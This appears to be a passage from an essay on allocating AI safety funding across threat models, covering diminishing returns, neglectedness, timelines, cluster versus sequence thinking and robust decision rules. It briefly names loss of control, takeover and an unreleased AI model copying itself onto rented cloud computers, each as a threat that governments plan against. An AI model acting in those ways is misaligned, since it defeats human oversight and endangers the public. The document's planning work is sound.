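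Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithmic model assumes. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. With square-root returns, the best shares are proportional to the square of the probability, and the foundation would spend about $19.7 million, $7.1 million and $3.2 million if tractability is again equal. AI safety is a young field, so this is a decent argument for concentrating more than proportionality suggests, though the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. The logarithmic formula also treats the first few dollars spent on any threat as extremely valuable, which is wrong for sums too small to pay for a working team.

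Generic capacity doesn't fit into these shares, because one dollar of it works against several threats at once. Suppose a generic dollar is k times as effective as a targeted dollar against each of n threats, where k is a fraction. Once the funder has divided the targeted money proportionally, the next targeted dollar adds the same amount wherever it goes. The first generic dollar adds k times that amount against each threat, or n × k times in total, so it is the better buy if k is greater than 1/n. With three threats at 50%, 30% and 20%, generic work has to be more than a third as effective as targeted work, compared with half under the break-even rule from the payoff table. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the case for generic capacity as well as for splitting.

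*A critique of The Precipice* proposes building resilience to an acceptable level before reducing specific risks, but does not specify that level. An expected-value planner would stop funding resilience once the next dollar would do more good against a specific risk. This rule is hard to reconcile with the essay, because the comparison requires probabilities that the essay treats as unreliable.

### Neglectedness

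A funder also has to count what others spend on the same threats. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the usual formula, in which the value of the next dollar is the product of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, and neglectedness is inversely proportional to total spending. If two threats are equally tractable and equally harmful, this again reduces to pᵢ/xᵢ, where xᵢ is now everyone's spending on threat i.

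Suppose one threat has a probability of 50% and others have already spent 100 units on it, while another has a probability of 20% and others have spent 10. The next unit gains 0.005 on the first threat (0.5/100) and 0.02 on the second (0.2/10), which is four times as much. The second threat remains the better use of money until spending on it reaches 40 units, when the next unit gains 0.005 on either. So a funder with 30 units should spend them all on the second threat, which brings the field's total spending into the same 5 to 2 ratio as the probabilities. Ord likewise advises individual donors to move the world's portfolio towards the ideal one instead of dividing their own donations in the ideal proportions.

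Past spending can mislead us about how neglected a threat is. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) counts all the resources that people will devote to a problem before they need the solution, including future spending. If governments are going to raise spending on the 20% threat from 10 units to 80 before it arrives, an extra unit gains about 0.0025 there, half what it gains on the 50% threat if spending on that threat stays at 100. A threat may look neglected today because it is still small and distant, but attract plenty of money as soon as it starts to hurt people.

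### Ord's argument for targeted work

Ord's best-known argument for targeted work is that it is neglected. According to the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, he holds that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He concludes that people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two should still favour targeted work. Under the logarithmic model, if broad work has 20,000 times the funding, the next dollar does as much good there as in targeted work only if broad work is 20,000 times as important and tractable, taken together, and few of its advocates would claim an advantage close to that size.

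He also answers the thought experiments in which a planner in 1500 or 1800 could have helped the future only by broad means. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about 1950. Targeted work was hopeless before anyone had those technologies, so its failure in earlier centuries is little evidence of how it would do now.

Ord sees some value in broad work. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he describes war between great powers as a risk factor, something that raises the chance of other catastrophes. He guesses that removing the possibility of such a war would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. Since he puts the total at one in six, this would cut the risk by more than one and a half percentage points, far more than stopping asteroids could.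 He worries that people concerned about existential risk will be too insular without the idea of risk factors, but also that the idea may lead them to drift into "generic work on things that everyone regards as important anyway", such as better education, and lose the advantage of working where hardly anybody else does.

The argument is convincing about education and peace in general. It is much weaker against generic work within AI safety, because its huge funding ratio depends on counting social goods that governments would pay for even if AI did not exist, and a system for reporting AI incidents isn't one of them. If funders had spent 20 units on AI incident reporting and response and 200 on misalignment research, neglectedness would favour the generic work by ten to one.

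Some resilience falls in between. Hospitals buy backup generators because of storms, and banks repair their software because of ordinary criminals. Money for AI safety would add little to what they already spend, so Ord's argument mostly holds here. But only a worry about AI would justify maintaining a way to run the power grid without AI, so funders outside AI safety are unlikely to pay for it. The useful test is therefore who would fund a measure anyway, and it applies within broad fields too. Diplomacy as a whole is well funded, but a channel through which two governments could explain an AI accident to each other might have almost no money.

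Unlisted pathways create a further difficulty for Ord's conclusion, because they are as neglected as anything can be, yet nobody can target work at them. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, recalls that Ord ranked unknown risks as the second or third largest. Todd suggests that people who think the coming decades are dangerous, but don't know which dangers are largest, should work on risk factors. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it would lead them back to crowded fields unless they chose risk factors that others had overlooked.

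### Leverage and probability

Some planners deliberately prioritize less probable futures. In the payoff table, the value of A-only is the probability of threat A multiplied by the 60 points that the work averts if A arrives, so both numbers matter equally. Writers on AI strategy call the second number leverage. If a budget could avert either 10 points of a threat with a 50% probability or 60 points of one with a 15% probability, the expected gains would be 5 and 9 points. The money should then go toward the less likely threat, even if nobody else were spending anything on either.

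*A critique of The Precipice* discusses a footnote in which Ord suggests one reason leverage might vary with the size of a risk. He supposes that a given effort changes the odds of a disaster by a fixed factor. Halving the odds cuts a 50% risk to 33%, a reduction of 17 percentage points, but cuts a 1% risk only to about 0.5% and a 95% risk only to about 90%, so effort achieves most against risks in the middle. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 95% still has reason to work on it, since halving those odds lowers the risk by about 4.5 points, far more than eliminating the 1% chance of dictatorship that remained in the earlier example would.

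Most of the published arguments about leverage concern timelines. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone then agreed that the later period was much more likely. He multiplied three ratios, using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- They judged early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
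- They judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people have a better idea of what will be useful soon.
- They expected the later problem to receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed the solution.

The product is 3.3 (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), so extra work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, in which today's work attracts more work at a steady exponential rate. The calculation then uses the work people have already done on each problem instead of the total future work. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.66 (0.22 × 3) and makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded only that early scenarios might well be underfunded.

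Modesty was appropriate because the researchers' estimates varied widely. Combining the lowest estimate for each of the three ratios makes work on early arrival about 0.12 times as valuable as work on late arrival, while combining the highest makes it 153 times as valuable. Any one researcher may not have held either combination, but a model with such a wide range of results is more useful for identifying what planners need to find out than for deciding how to divide a budget.

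Cotton-Barratt also thought that people might neglect early scenarios to avoid embarrassment. If AI does not come soon, someone who spent 20 years preparing for it will appear to have wasted that time. He defended work on early scenarios partly because distant ones are hard to picture. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, quotes him as saying that "we have more leverage over the near-term scenarios", since work for distant ones may turn out to be completely confused. Kumar's own example was of researchers spending years making deep neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use an entirely different design. Ten years later, the leading systems are still deep neural networks, so that work would not have been wasted so far.

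A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, agrees with much of the post but thinks most people should focus on short timelines, because less will have changed by then and riskier worlds offer more scope for reducing risk. MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply to this kind of reasoning in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines leave more time to learn and to gather resources. They report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources two to six times between 2027 and 2035.

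MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this, but funders probably can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully without time to train people and start projects. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, they favour focusing on timelines of more than ten years, because a takeover is then less likely to make the work pointless.

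These conclusions affect the choice of strategy as well as date. Cotton-Barratt thought that work for early arrival might have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that researchers would have solved at least some cases. For late arrival, he saw more value in drawing people into the field. He preferred a split strategy, with separate efforts for early and late arrival, to a search for one strategy that handled both well. Ord similarly advises people who act long before a threat to build knowledge and capacity, because early action is more powerful but easier to waste. A funder could follow both men's advice by paying for specific defences against the threats expected soonest and for general capacity to deal with the rest.

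The best way to divide a budget also depends on what everyone else is preparing for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. Without that analysis, a planner who calls short timelines neglected is guessing at one of the most important inputs to the calculation.

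## Cluster thinking and sequence thinking

An expected-value model produces an answer even when its inputs are guesses, so planners have to decide how far to trust it. Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI could favour either by a wide margin, depending on whose estimates he used. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, described two ways of handling such answers in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

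Sequence thinking relies on a single model of the world. Planners break a decision into questions, make a best guess on each, and accept whatever the guesses together imply. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X". Cluster thinkers look at the decision from several perspectives, note which choice each one supports, and weigh those conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or just the observation that similar plans have usually failed. Cluster thinkers limit the influence of the least certain perspectives, however large the benefits those perspectives imply.

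### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds of eventual space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then applies discounts. He halves the vaccination estimate for flattering data and halves it again for doubts about competence, which leaves a quarter. He cuts the space estimate by 95% for speculative calculations, then by 75% for greater doubts about competence, 80% for less favourable expert opinion and 95% for the weaker track record of such charities, which leaves one part in 8,000. These discounts favour vaccination by a factor of 2,000, so the space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, as it was in Karnofsky's example.

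A cluster thinker considering the same facts gives the space charity only a little credit for coming out ahead in the calculation, because the calculation is so uncertain. They choose the vaccination charity because its estimate is good and fairly reliable, it is a better organisation, experts support it, and charities of its kind have a better track record.

Karnofsky uses "sandboxing" to mean limiting the weight an uncertain perspective can get. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Assigning the argument a low probability would not have the same effect, because an improbable claim can still dominate an expected-value calculation if the stakes are high enough. The limit depends on robustness, which is roughly the chance that a conclusion would hold up given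 more information and better thinking. Karnofsky later told a commenter that moderately certain arguments can matter a lot and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. If a calculation is robust enough, cluster thinking and sequence thinking lead to the same decision.

He also published a formal version, which in its simplest form averages the estimates, weighting each by the inverse square of its uncertainty. Suppose one model's estimate of a grant's value is 1,000, give or take 10, and another's is 10,000, give or take 100. The combined estimate is (1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²), or about 1,089. If the second model's estimate and uncertainty both grow tenfold, to 100,000 give or take 1,000, the combined estimate falls to about 1,010. If only the estimate grew, the combined estimate would rise to about 1,980, so the formula limits the effect of extreme estimates only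 when their uncertainty grows too.

Nick Beckstead, who supplied the first pair of numbers, thought 1,089 was the wrong answer because the second model makes a value above 1,000 almost certain. Cotton-Barratt added that when two confident models disagree radically, the truth probably isn't in between, and that one of them is badly wrong and somebody should find out which. Karnofsky defended the result but said the formula was very poorly suited to making actual decisions.

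### Choosing and exploring

Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on a long series of them. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten propositions that together imply that one should sign up for cryonics, which means freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. Hanson gave each proposition a probability of 50–80%, so the chance that all ten hold is between 0.1% and 11%. If one proposition deserved 0.001% instead of 50%, the result would be 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a necessary condition would inflate the result in the same way. Karnofsky expects such errors mostly to make unusual plans look better than they are.

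A chain of reasoning can also lead to an underestimate of the danger. Someone who lists the steps to a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities will get too low a figure if other routes lead to the same outcome. A planner who relies on one chain may therefore spend too much on a favourite threat or dismiss a real one.

Karnofsky also argues that successful prediction systems in fields such as finance and politics combine several models and stop any one from dominating. In such a system, a component that differed from the others by a factor of ten billion would probably contain a coding error. He draws on the election forecaster Nate Silver and on Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement. This is decent evidence for combining views, but election forecasters can check their methods against past results. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people choosing among speculative causes often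 have data on parts of a model but none on the outcome they want to predict, and this is true of anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Cluster thinking has a further advantage in dealing with pathways that no one has listed. Karnofsky expects most of the effects of charitable giving to come from factors he hasn't thought of, and he considers expert opinion and common-sense morality good guides to the direction of those factors' effects. He also thinks that sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and act on it instead of looking for reasons to change it.

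Yet he thinks the world needs more of both kinds of thinking, especially sequence thinking. An explicit chain lets other people see the assumptions and challenge them, while cluster thinkers often can't explain how they weighed many vague impressions. He has noticed that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply. They are also better at producing ideas that contradict conventional wisdom. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice.

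For AI safety, this suggests that researchers should be freer than funders to concentrate on a single argument. A researcher can follow one argument about deceptive AI to its conclusion, because the field gains something even if the argument is flawed, but a funder who puts a whole budget behind the same argument is relying on it being right.

### A measure that depends on a harder one

Suppose a funder is considering a campaign to make AI developers report their most capable models to the government. Its staff believe the reports will matter only if legislators also pass a second law, much harder to pass, that would let officials stop a dangerous model. They give the campaign a 60% chance of success and the second law a 10% chance, and expect the two together to avert 50 points of harm. The expected gain is 3 points (0.6 × 0.1 × 50). If another grant of the same size would avert 4 points,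 a sequence thinker turns the campaign down.

A cluster thinker would give this result some weight, but would notice that the 10% is a guess and that an estimate of 14% would reverse the decision. People who know the legislature may favour the campaign, and reporting rules may have proved useful in other industries. If so, a cluster thinker would probably fund the campaign.

tlevin, who works on US AI policy at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) and usually posts in a personal capacity, started an exchange about such choices on the forum LessWrong. People at an effective altruism conference had often asked whether a particular policy or technical win would matter without some harder win as well. To tlevin, the smaller win still seemed really useful, since the harder effort could fail completely and the smaller one turn out to matter enormously. The post attributed the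 disagreement to something like the difference between cluster and sequence thinking.

One commenter objected that a sequence thinker can do this too. Anyone who can describe how the smaller win would help can add that mechanism to the model. Suppose that reporting would avert 5 points even without the harder law, because officials who learn of a dangerous capability early can warn hospitals. The campaign's expected gain is then 5.7 points (0.6 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5)), so the sequence thinker funds it too.

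A respondent conceded the point but argued that sequence thinkers tend to use simple models with too few causal links, which leads them to conclude wrongly that some parts of a plan are necessary and others useless. The objector answered that Karnofsky's distinction is between using one model and weighing the conclusions of several, and that leaving out a benefit someone has already foreseen is a separate mistake. The objector also suspected that the claim about sequence thinkers' habits rested mostly on impressions.

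The objector is right about the definition, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence about the habits. But the two styles still differ in how they treat benefits that nobody can describe in advance. A cluster thinker can count some of these benefits in favor of a reporting office because similar offices have proved useful in unexpected ways, while a sequence thinker has to give them a number, which would be a guess. The same difference applies to the benefits of generic capacity against unlisted pathways.

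In an earlier discussion, tlevin had defended small policy wins by citing the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They had given the US government an office to collect information about the most capable models and the legal authority to do so. The government could then expand both without having to create them. If a reporting office in the worked example raised the harder law's chances from 10% to 15%, the campaign's expected gain would rise again, to about 7 points. However, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so this small win was easier to reverse than tlevin had hoped.

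Akash, another commenter in that discussion, had argued that the credit such steps deserve depends partly on the threat model. People who think voluntary standards greatly reduce AI risk should value them highly, while people who think much stronger measures are necessary should give more credit to those who argue for such measures. tlevin doubted that this difference was decisive except on very short timelines. If there were no time left to build on small wins, tlevin thought it would be better to take "a 2% shot" at the policy that would work, but that even five years would be enough to favour smaller steps.

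### Strange conclusions and shared assumptions

Robert Wiblin objected to capping in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Suppose a donor who believes that the solar system is all there is scores space colonisation 5 out of 5 for importance, but still prefers another charity. If astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, the score cannot rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails in the cases that matter most, which could lower its average result. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought sequence thinking also led to plainly irrational choices.

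Beckstead also worried about ordinary decisions. If three people object that an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, and a fourth can imagine how it would cause a nuclear meltdown, he thought the fourth objection should be able to outweigh the others. Karnofsky partly answers this by explaining that certainty only limits how much weight an argument can get. A moderately plausible meltdown can outweigh bad manners, but a very speculative one still can't, however many deaths it would cause.

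Karnofsky's own views on AI show a drawback of capping the weight of any one argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls first encountering the idea of risk from advanced AI in 2007. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, so he guessed that the experts had good reasons, and he saw the topic as a "strange preoccupation" of the effective altruism community. As he got to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had treated the experts' silence as evidence against the risk when they had barely studied it. By 2016 he advocated funding the work and thought that simple, surprising arguments with no clear flaw generally deserved serious attention until somebody found one.

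The cap delayed Karnofsky's support but didn't prevent it, because he changed his mind as the evidence became more robust. Such a delay might be tolerable if advanced AI is decades away, but disastrous if it is only a few years away. But one strange idea that deserved more attention doesn't show that most strange ideas do, and nobody has counted the bad ideas that the same caution kept from being funded.

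Carl Shulman, another commenter on the essay, argued that enormous gaps between causes often appear because people have worked out the largest possible gains for one cause and not for the other. An analyst who counts effects on future generations for AI safety should also count them for the alternatives. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes another precaution, which is to adjust key inputs sceptically and routinely check how much the result changes when those inputs change. Both methods work inside a single model, so sequence thinkers can reduce their exposure to bad guesses without capping the weight of any argument.

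Cluster thinking has a problem when the perspectives it combines share assumptions. Cotton-Barratt imagined someone with two models, A and B, who then adds a slight variation on A. The combined answer may change considerably, even though the person has learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution was probably to keep track of how independent the models are. He said his simplified formula wrongly assumed that they were independent, and so exaggerated how much robustness each additional model adds.

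Five equally uncertain perspectives whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 contain only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8)). For example, an AI safety planner may find that a laboratory, a government and an industry body all list biological attack as a danger. If all three drew on the same early studies, their agreement provides little more evidence than one list would. To make a cluster more reliable, planners need perspectives that could be wrong for different reasons.

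Cluster thinking also risks rationalisation. Beckstead noted that someone with ten arguments for a view can dismiss the loss of one because nine are left. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other nine whenever one gets "a good pummeling".

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky turned these ideas into a policy for Open Philanthropy, a large funder, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, helping farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy would put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, though not necessarily equal amounts. Karnofsky had difficulty modelling his uncertainty about worldviews formally and thought it was probably something like cluster thinking.

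The policy requires strong uncertainty and steeply diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. If a grant to one of the other nine achieves 1 unit of good, giving one grant to each of the ten achieves 14 (5 + 9). On Karnofsky's guess, giving all the money to the best achieves only 10 (5 × 2). Concentrating beats an even spread only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

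The best division is an uneven spread. If returns fall at the same rate at every scale, the funder should give the favourite about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. A funder can therefore diversify and still put more than half of a budget behind a best guess.

Karnofsky also imagines that the funder has misjudged the ten, so that an unknown one is really worth 1,000 units per grant and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then achieves about 1,011 units on average, while betting everything on the apparent favourite achieves about 208. Diminishing returns explain this difference. If ten times the money achieved ten times as much, the bet would average about 1,040 units, slightly more than spreading.

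Another of his reasons for diversifying was that people with different values, bargaining before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should support everyone's main causes. This applies less well within AI safety, where advocates of different threat models mostly want to prevent the same kinds of harm and disagree about facts. He also reasoned that staff who already know several fields can expand work in one quickly if the funder changes its mind. This applies directly to AI safety, because a funder with a biosecurity expert and an alignment researcher can move money between the two threats far sooner than one that has to hire.

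Two years later, Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend partly on how plausible the worldview was, how much value was at stake, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. A speculative worldview could then receive a lot of the money, but not all of it.

Karnofsky later concentrated on AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy distributed, wrote that he hoped to explain the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, which worked on humanity's long-term future, and to persuade more people to join his efforts. This is consistent with the 2016 policy, which he recommended for large funders but did not think made sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause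 was far better than the rest. A single career, like a small donation, rarely runs into the diminishing returns that make a large funder spread its money.

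## Decision rules that do without probabilities

Cluster thinkers limit the influence of uncertain estimates, but they still have to judge how uncertain each one is. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method RAND researchers developed around 2000, starts with a plan instead. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts normally predict the future and then look for the best plan. In RDM, they test a plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common.

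### Testing a plan against many futures

First, the decision-makers agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run the model many times and use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate failures from successes. The group decides whether protecting against those conditions is worth the cost, or starts again with a better plan.

The 2005 long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the local economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Nearly all the failures came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping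 into the aquifers, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water. If any of the three was missing, the plan generally did fine.

The agency could act on this without knowing how likely the combination was. Failures fell to about 30 when the plan kept the same first steps but added a check every five years on whether supply was falling behind demand, with corrections if it was. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water reduced failures to 25, and the agency chose that version. Most of the improvement therefore came from committing to monitor and adjust. This is encouraging for generic capacity, but some of the AI threats that planners fear most may come without warning, unlike a drying climate, which gives years of notice.

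RDM can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee to insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack costing more than $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND could show that this conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption without predicting terrorist attacks, because the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

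In both cases the analysts had a working model to run. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of RDM and similar techniques for frontier AI as largely untested. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad say that RDM is too recent for anyone to have observed how well it guides policy over the very long run, so they think its appeal for such decisions has to come from intuitions about what is reasonable.

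### Worst cases and regrets

RDM shows where plans fail, but planners still need a rule for choosing among them. Two older rules require no probabilities, and both are easy to apply to the payoff table from the discussion of expected value. The table below adds a plan that splits spending evenly between threats A and B, assuming that results are proportional to spending.

| Strategy | Threat A | Threat B | Unlisted pathway | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
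|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B-only | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Generic | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Even split | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, a planner chooses the strategy with the best worst payoff. The generic strategy wins because it averts 25 points in every future, while each of the others might avert none. But only the worst payoff counts under this rule, so a generic strategy that averted a single point in every future would still beat one that averted 60 against either named threat and none against an unlisted pathway. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews methods for the economics of climate change, says that decisions made this way are often too conservative.

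Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A strategy's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the strategy's own payoff. If threat A arrives, A-only averts 60 points and generic averts 25, so generic has a regret of 35. The even split has a regret of 30 under either named threat and 25 under the unlisted pathway. Its largest regret is therefore 30, which is lower than that of any other strategy in the table, so the planner chooses the split.

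The split ranks first under the regret rule even though it does nothing against an unlisted pathway, because no strategy in the table does much better there. The rule gives little weight to disasters that no one could have done much to prevent, so unlisted pathways count for less if generic capacity works poorly against them. A planner using the worst-case rule will still prefer generic capacity as long as it achieves anything at all.

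An expected-value planner would find it strange for the split to win, since its expected value can never exceed that of the better of the two targeted strategies. The split has a higher expected value than the generic strategy only if the combined probability of the two named threats is more than five-sixths.

The regret rule's choice also depends on the number of named threats. Suppose there are n, each with its own targeted strategy that averts 60 points. An even split among them has a regret of 60 × (1 − 1/n) whenever one of them arrives. That is 30 with two threats, 40 with three and 45 with four, while the regret of generic capacity stays at 35 if it works equally well against every threat. The rule therefore favours the split with two threats and generic capacity with three or more, so it would favour generic capacity for the four common classes of AI threat model. Diminishing returns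 make the split more attractive. If half a budget averts 42 points instead of 30, the two-way split's largest regret falls to 25.

Regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose we add a specialised strategy for novel dangers that would avert 60 points of an unlisted pathway and nothing else. Its own largest regret is 60, so a planner who follows the rule won't choose it. But it raises the best possible payoff for that pathway from 25 to 60, which raises the split's largest regret to 60 and leaves generic's at 35. The planner should now switch from the split to generic because of an option she has rejected.

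The worst-case rule's result depends on which futures are listed. If the column for unlisted pathways is removed, the split's worst payoff is 30 and generic preparation's is 25, so the split wins under both rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns". The column for unlisted pathways is a placeholder for everything else, and the 25 in it is a guess about how well generic preparation would work against something nobody has described.

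RDM researchers often use a less strict test and look for a strategy that does well enough in as many futures as possible. The result depends on what counts as well enough, which is hard to define. If the minimum is 25 points averted, the generic option passes in all three futures and the split passes in two. Raising the minimum to 30 makes the generic option fail in all three, while the split still passes in two. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on where to set the standard when it is a limit on regret.

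They do give a good reason for counting the futures in which a strategy is good enough instead of those in which it is best. They compare the choice to an election. If 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mix wins. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable avoids this vote splitting. AI planners would have the same problem if they compared one targeted strategy with several similar generic ones and counted only the futures in which each came first.

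Such disagreement is common in practice. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, sought to explain why different measures of robustness can rank the same options differently, and tested their explanation on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* applied five measures to European energy policy and found that each emphasised a different aspect of robustness. Anyone who calls an AI safety plan "robust" should therefore name the rule they used and, preferably, show which plan they would have chosen under the others.

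Planners can also combine these rules with probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 climate-economy model structures from the published literature and derived a candidate policy from each. The researchers averaged over uncertain numbers within each structure, but used minimax regret to compare policies across structures because they saw no good basis for assigning probabilities to them. An AI planner could similarly use probabilities for criminal cyberattacks, which have a historical record, and minimax regret for the choice between preparing for cyberattacks and preparing for loss of control.

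### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) applied the principles of RDM to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They think it is easier to say what a government would need to do in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. For example, officials can work out now who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the model down.

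The researchers covered four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-enabled cyberattack. They wanted a varied set of scenarios, partly to avoid the bias of earlier US planning scenarios, most of which concerned terrorism. So they chose three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For biological attack, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether the actor had authority to use the capability, and whether access to it was concentrated or widespread. For loss of control, they asked about concentration, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun improving itself. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe. Eight combinations in each of four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place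 and 29 in another.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The raters asked three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

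Five decision rules turned the ratings into priorities. For each rule, the score is the share of scenarios in which a capability meets the rule's conditions:

- The "no-regret" rule counts scenarios in which the capability is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe.
- The "decisive-only" rule requires a major effect on the course of the crisis.
- The "do-no-harm" rule accepts partial effects but allows no cost beyond money and effort.
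- The "load-bearing" rule requires that the capability helps and has no substitute.
- The "worst-case" rule has the same requirement, but counts only scenarios that threaten human survival.

Despite the similar names, none of these is the worst-case or regret rule from the payoff table. They all count scenarios.

Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios (about one), while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32% (about nine). Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario and containment matters enormously in a minority of them, which resembles the choice in the payoff table between 25 points in every future and 60 in one.

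Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules continue to produce nearly the same ranking, a government could act before it has settled its attitude to risk. But agreement among these rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five count partly effective capabilities and so favour those that help a little in many scenarios. The decisive-only rule, which does not count them, produced a different result. The worst-case ranking also rests on only seven scenarios.

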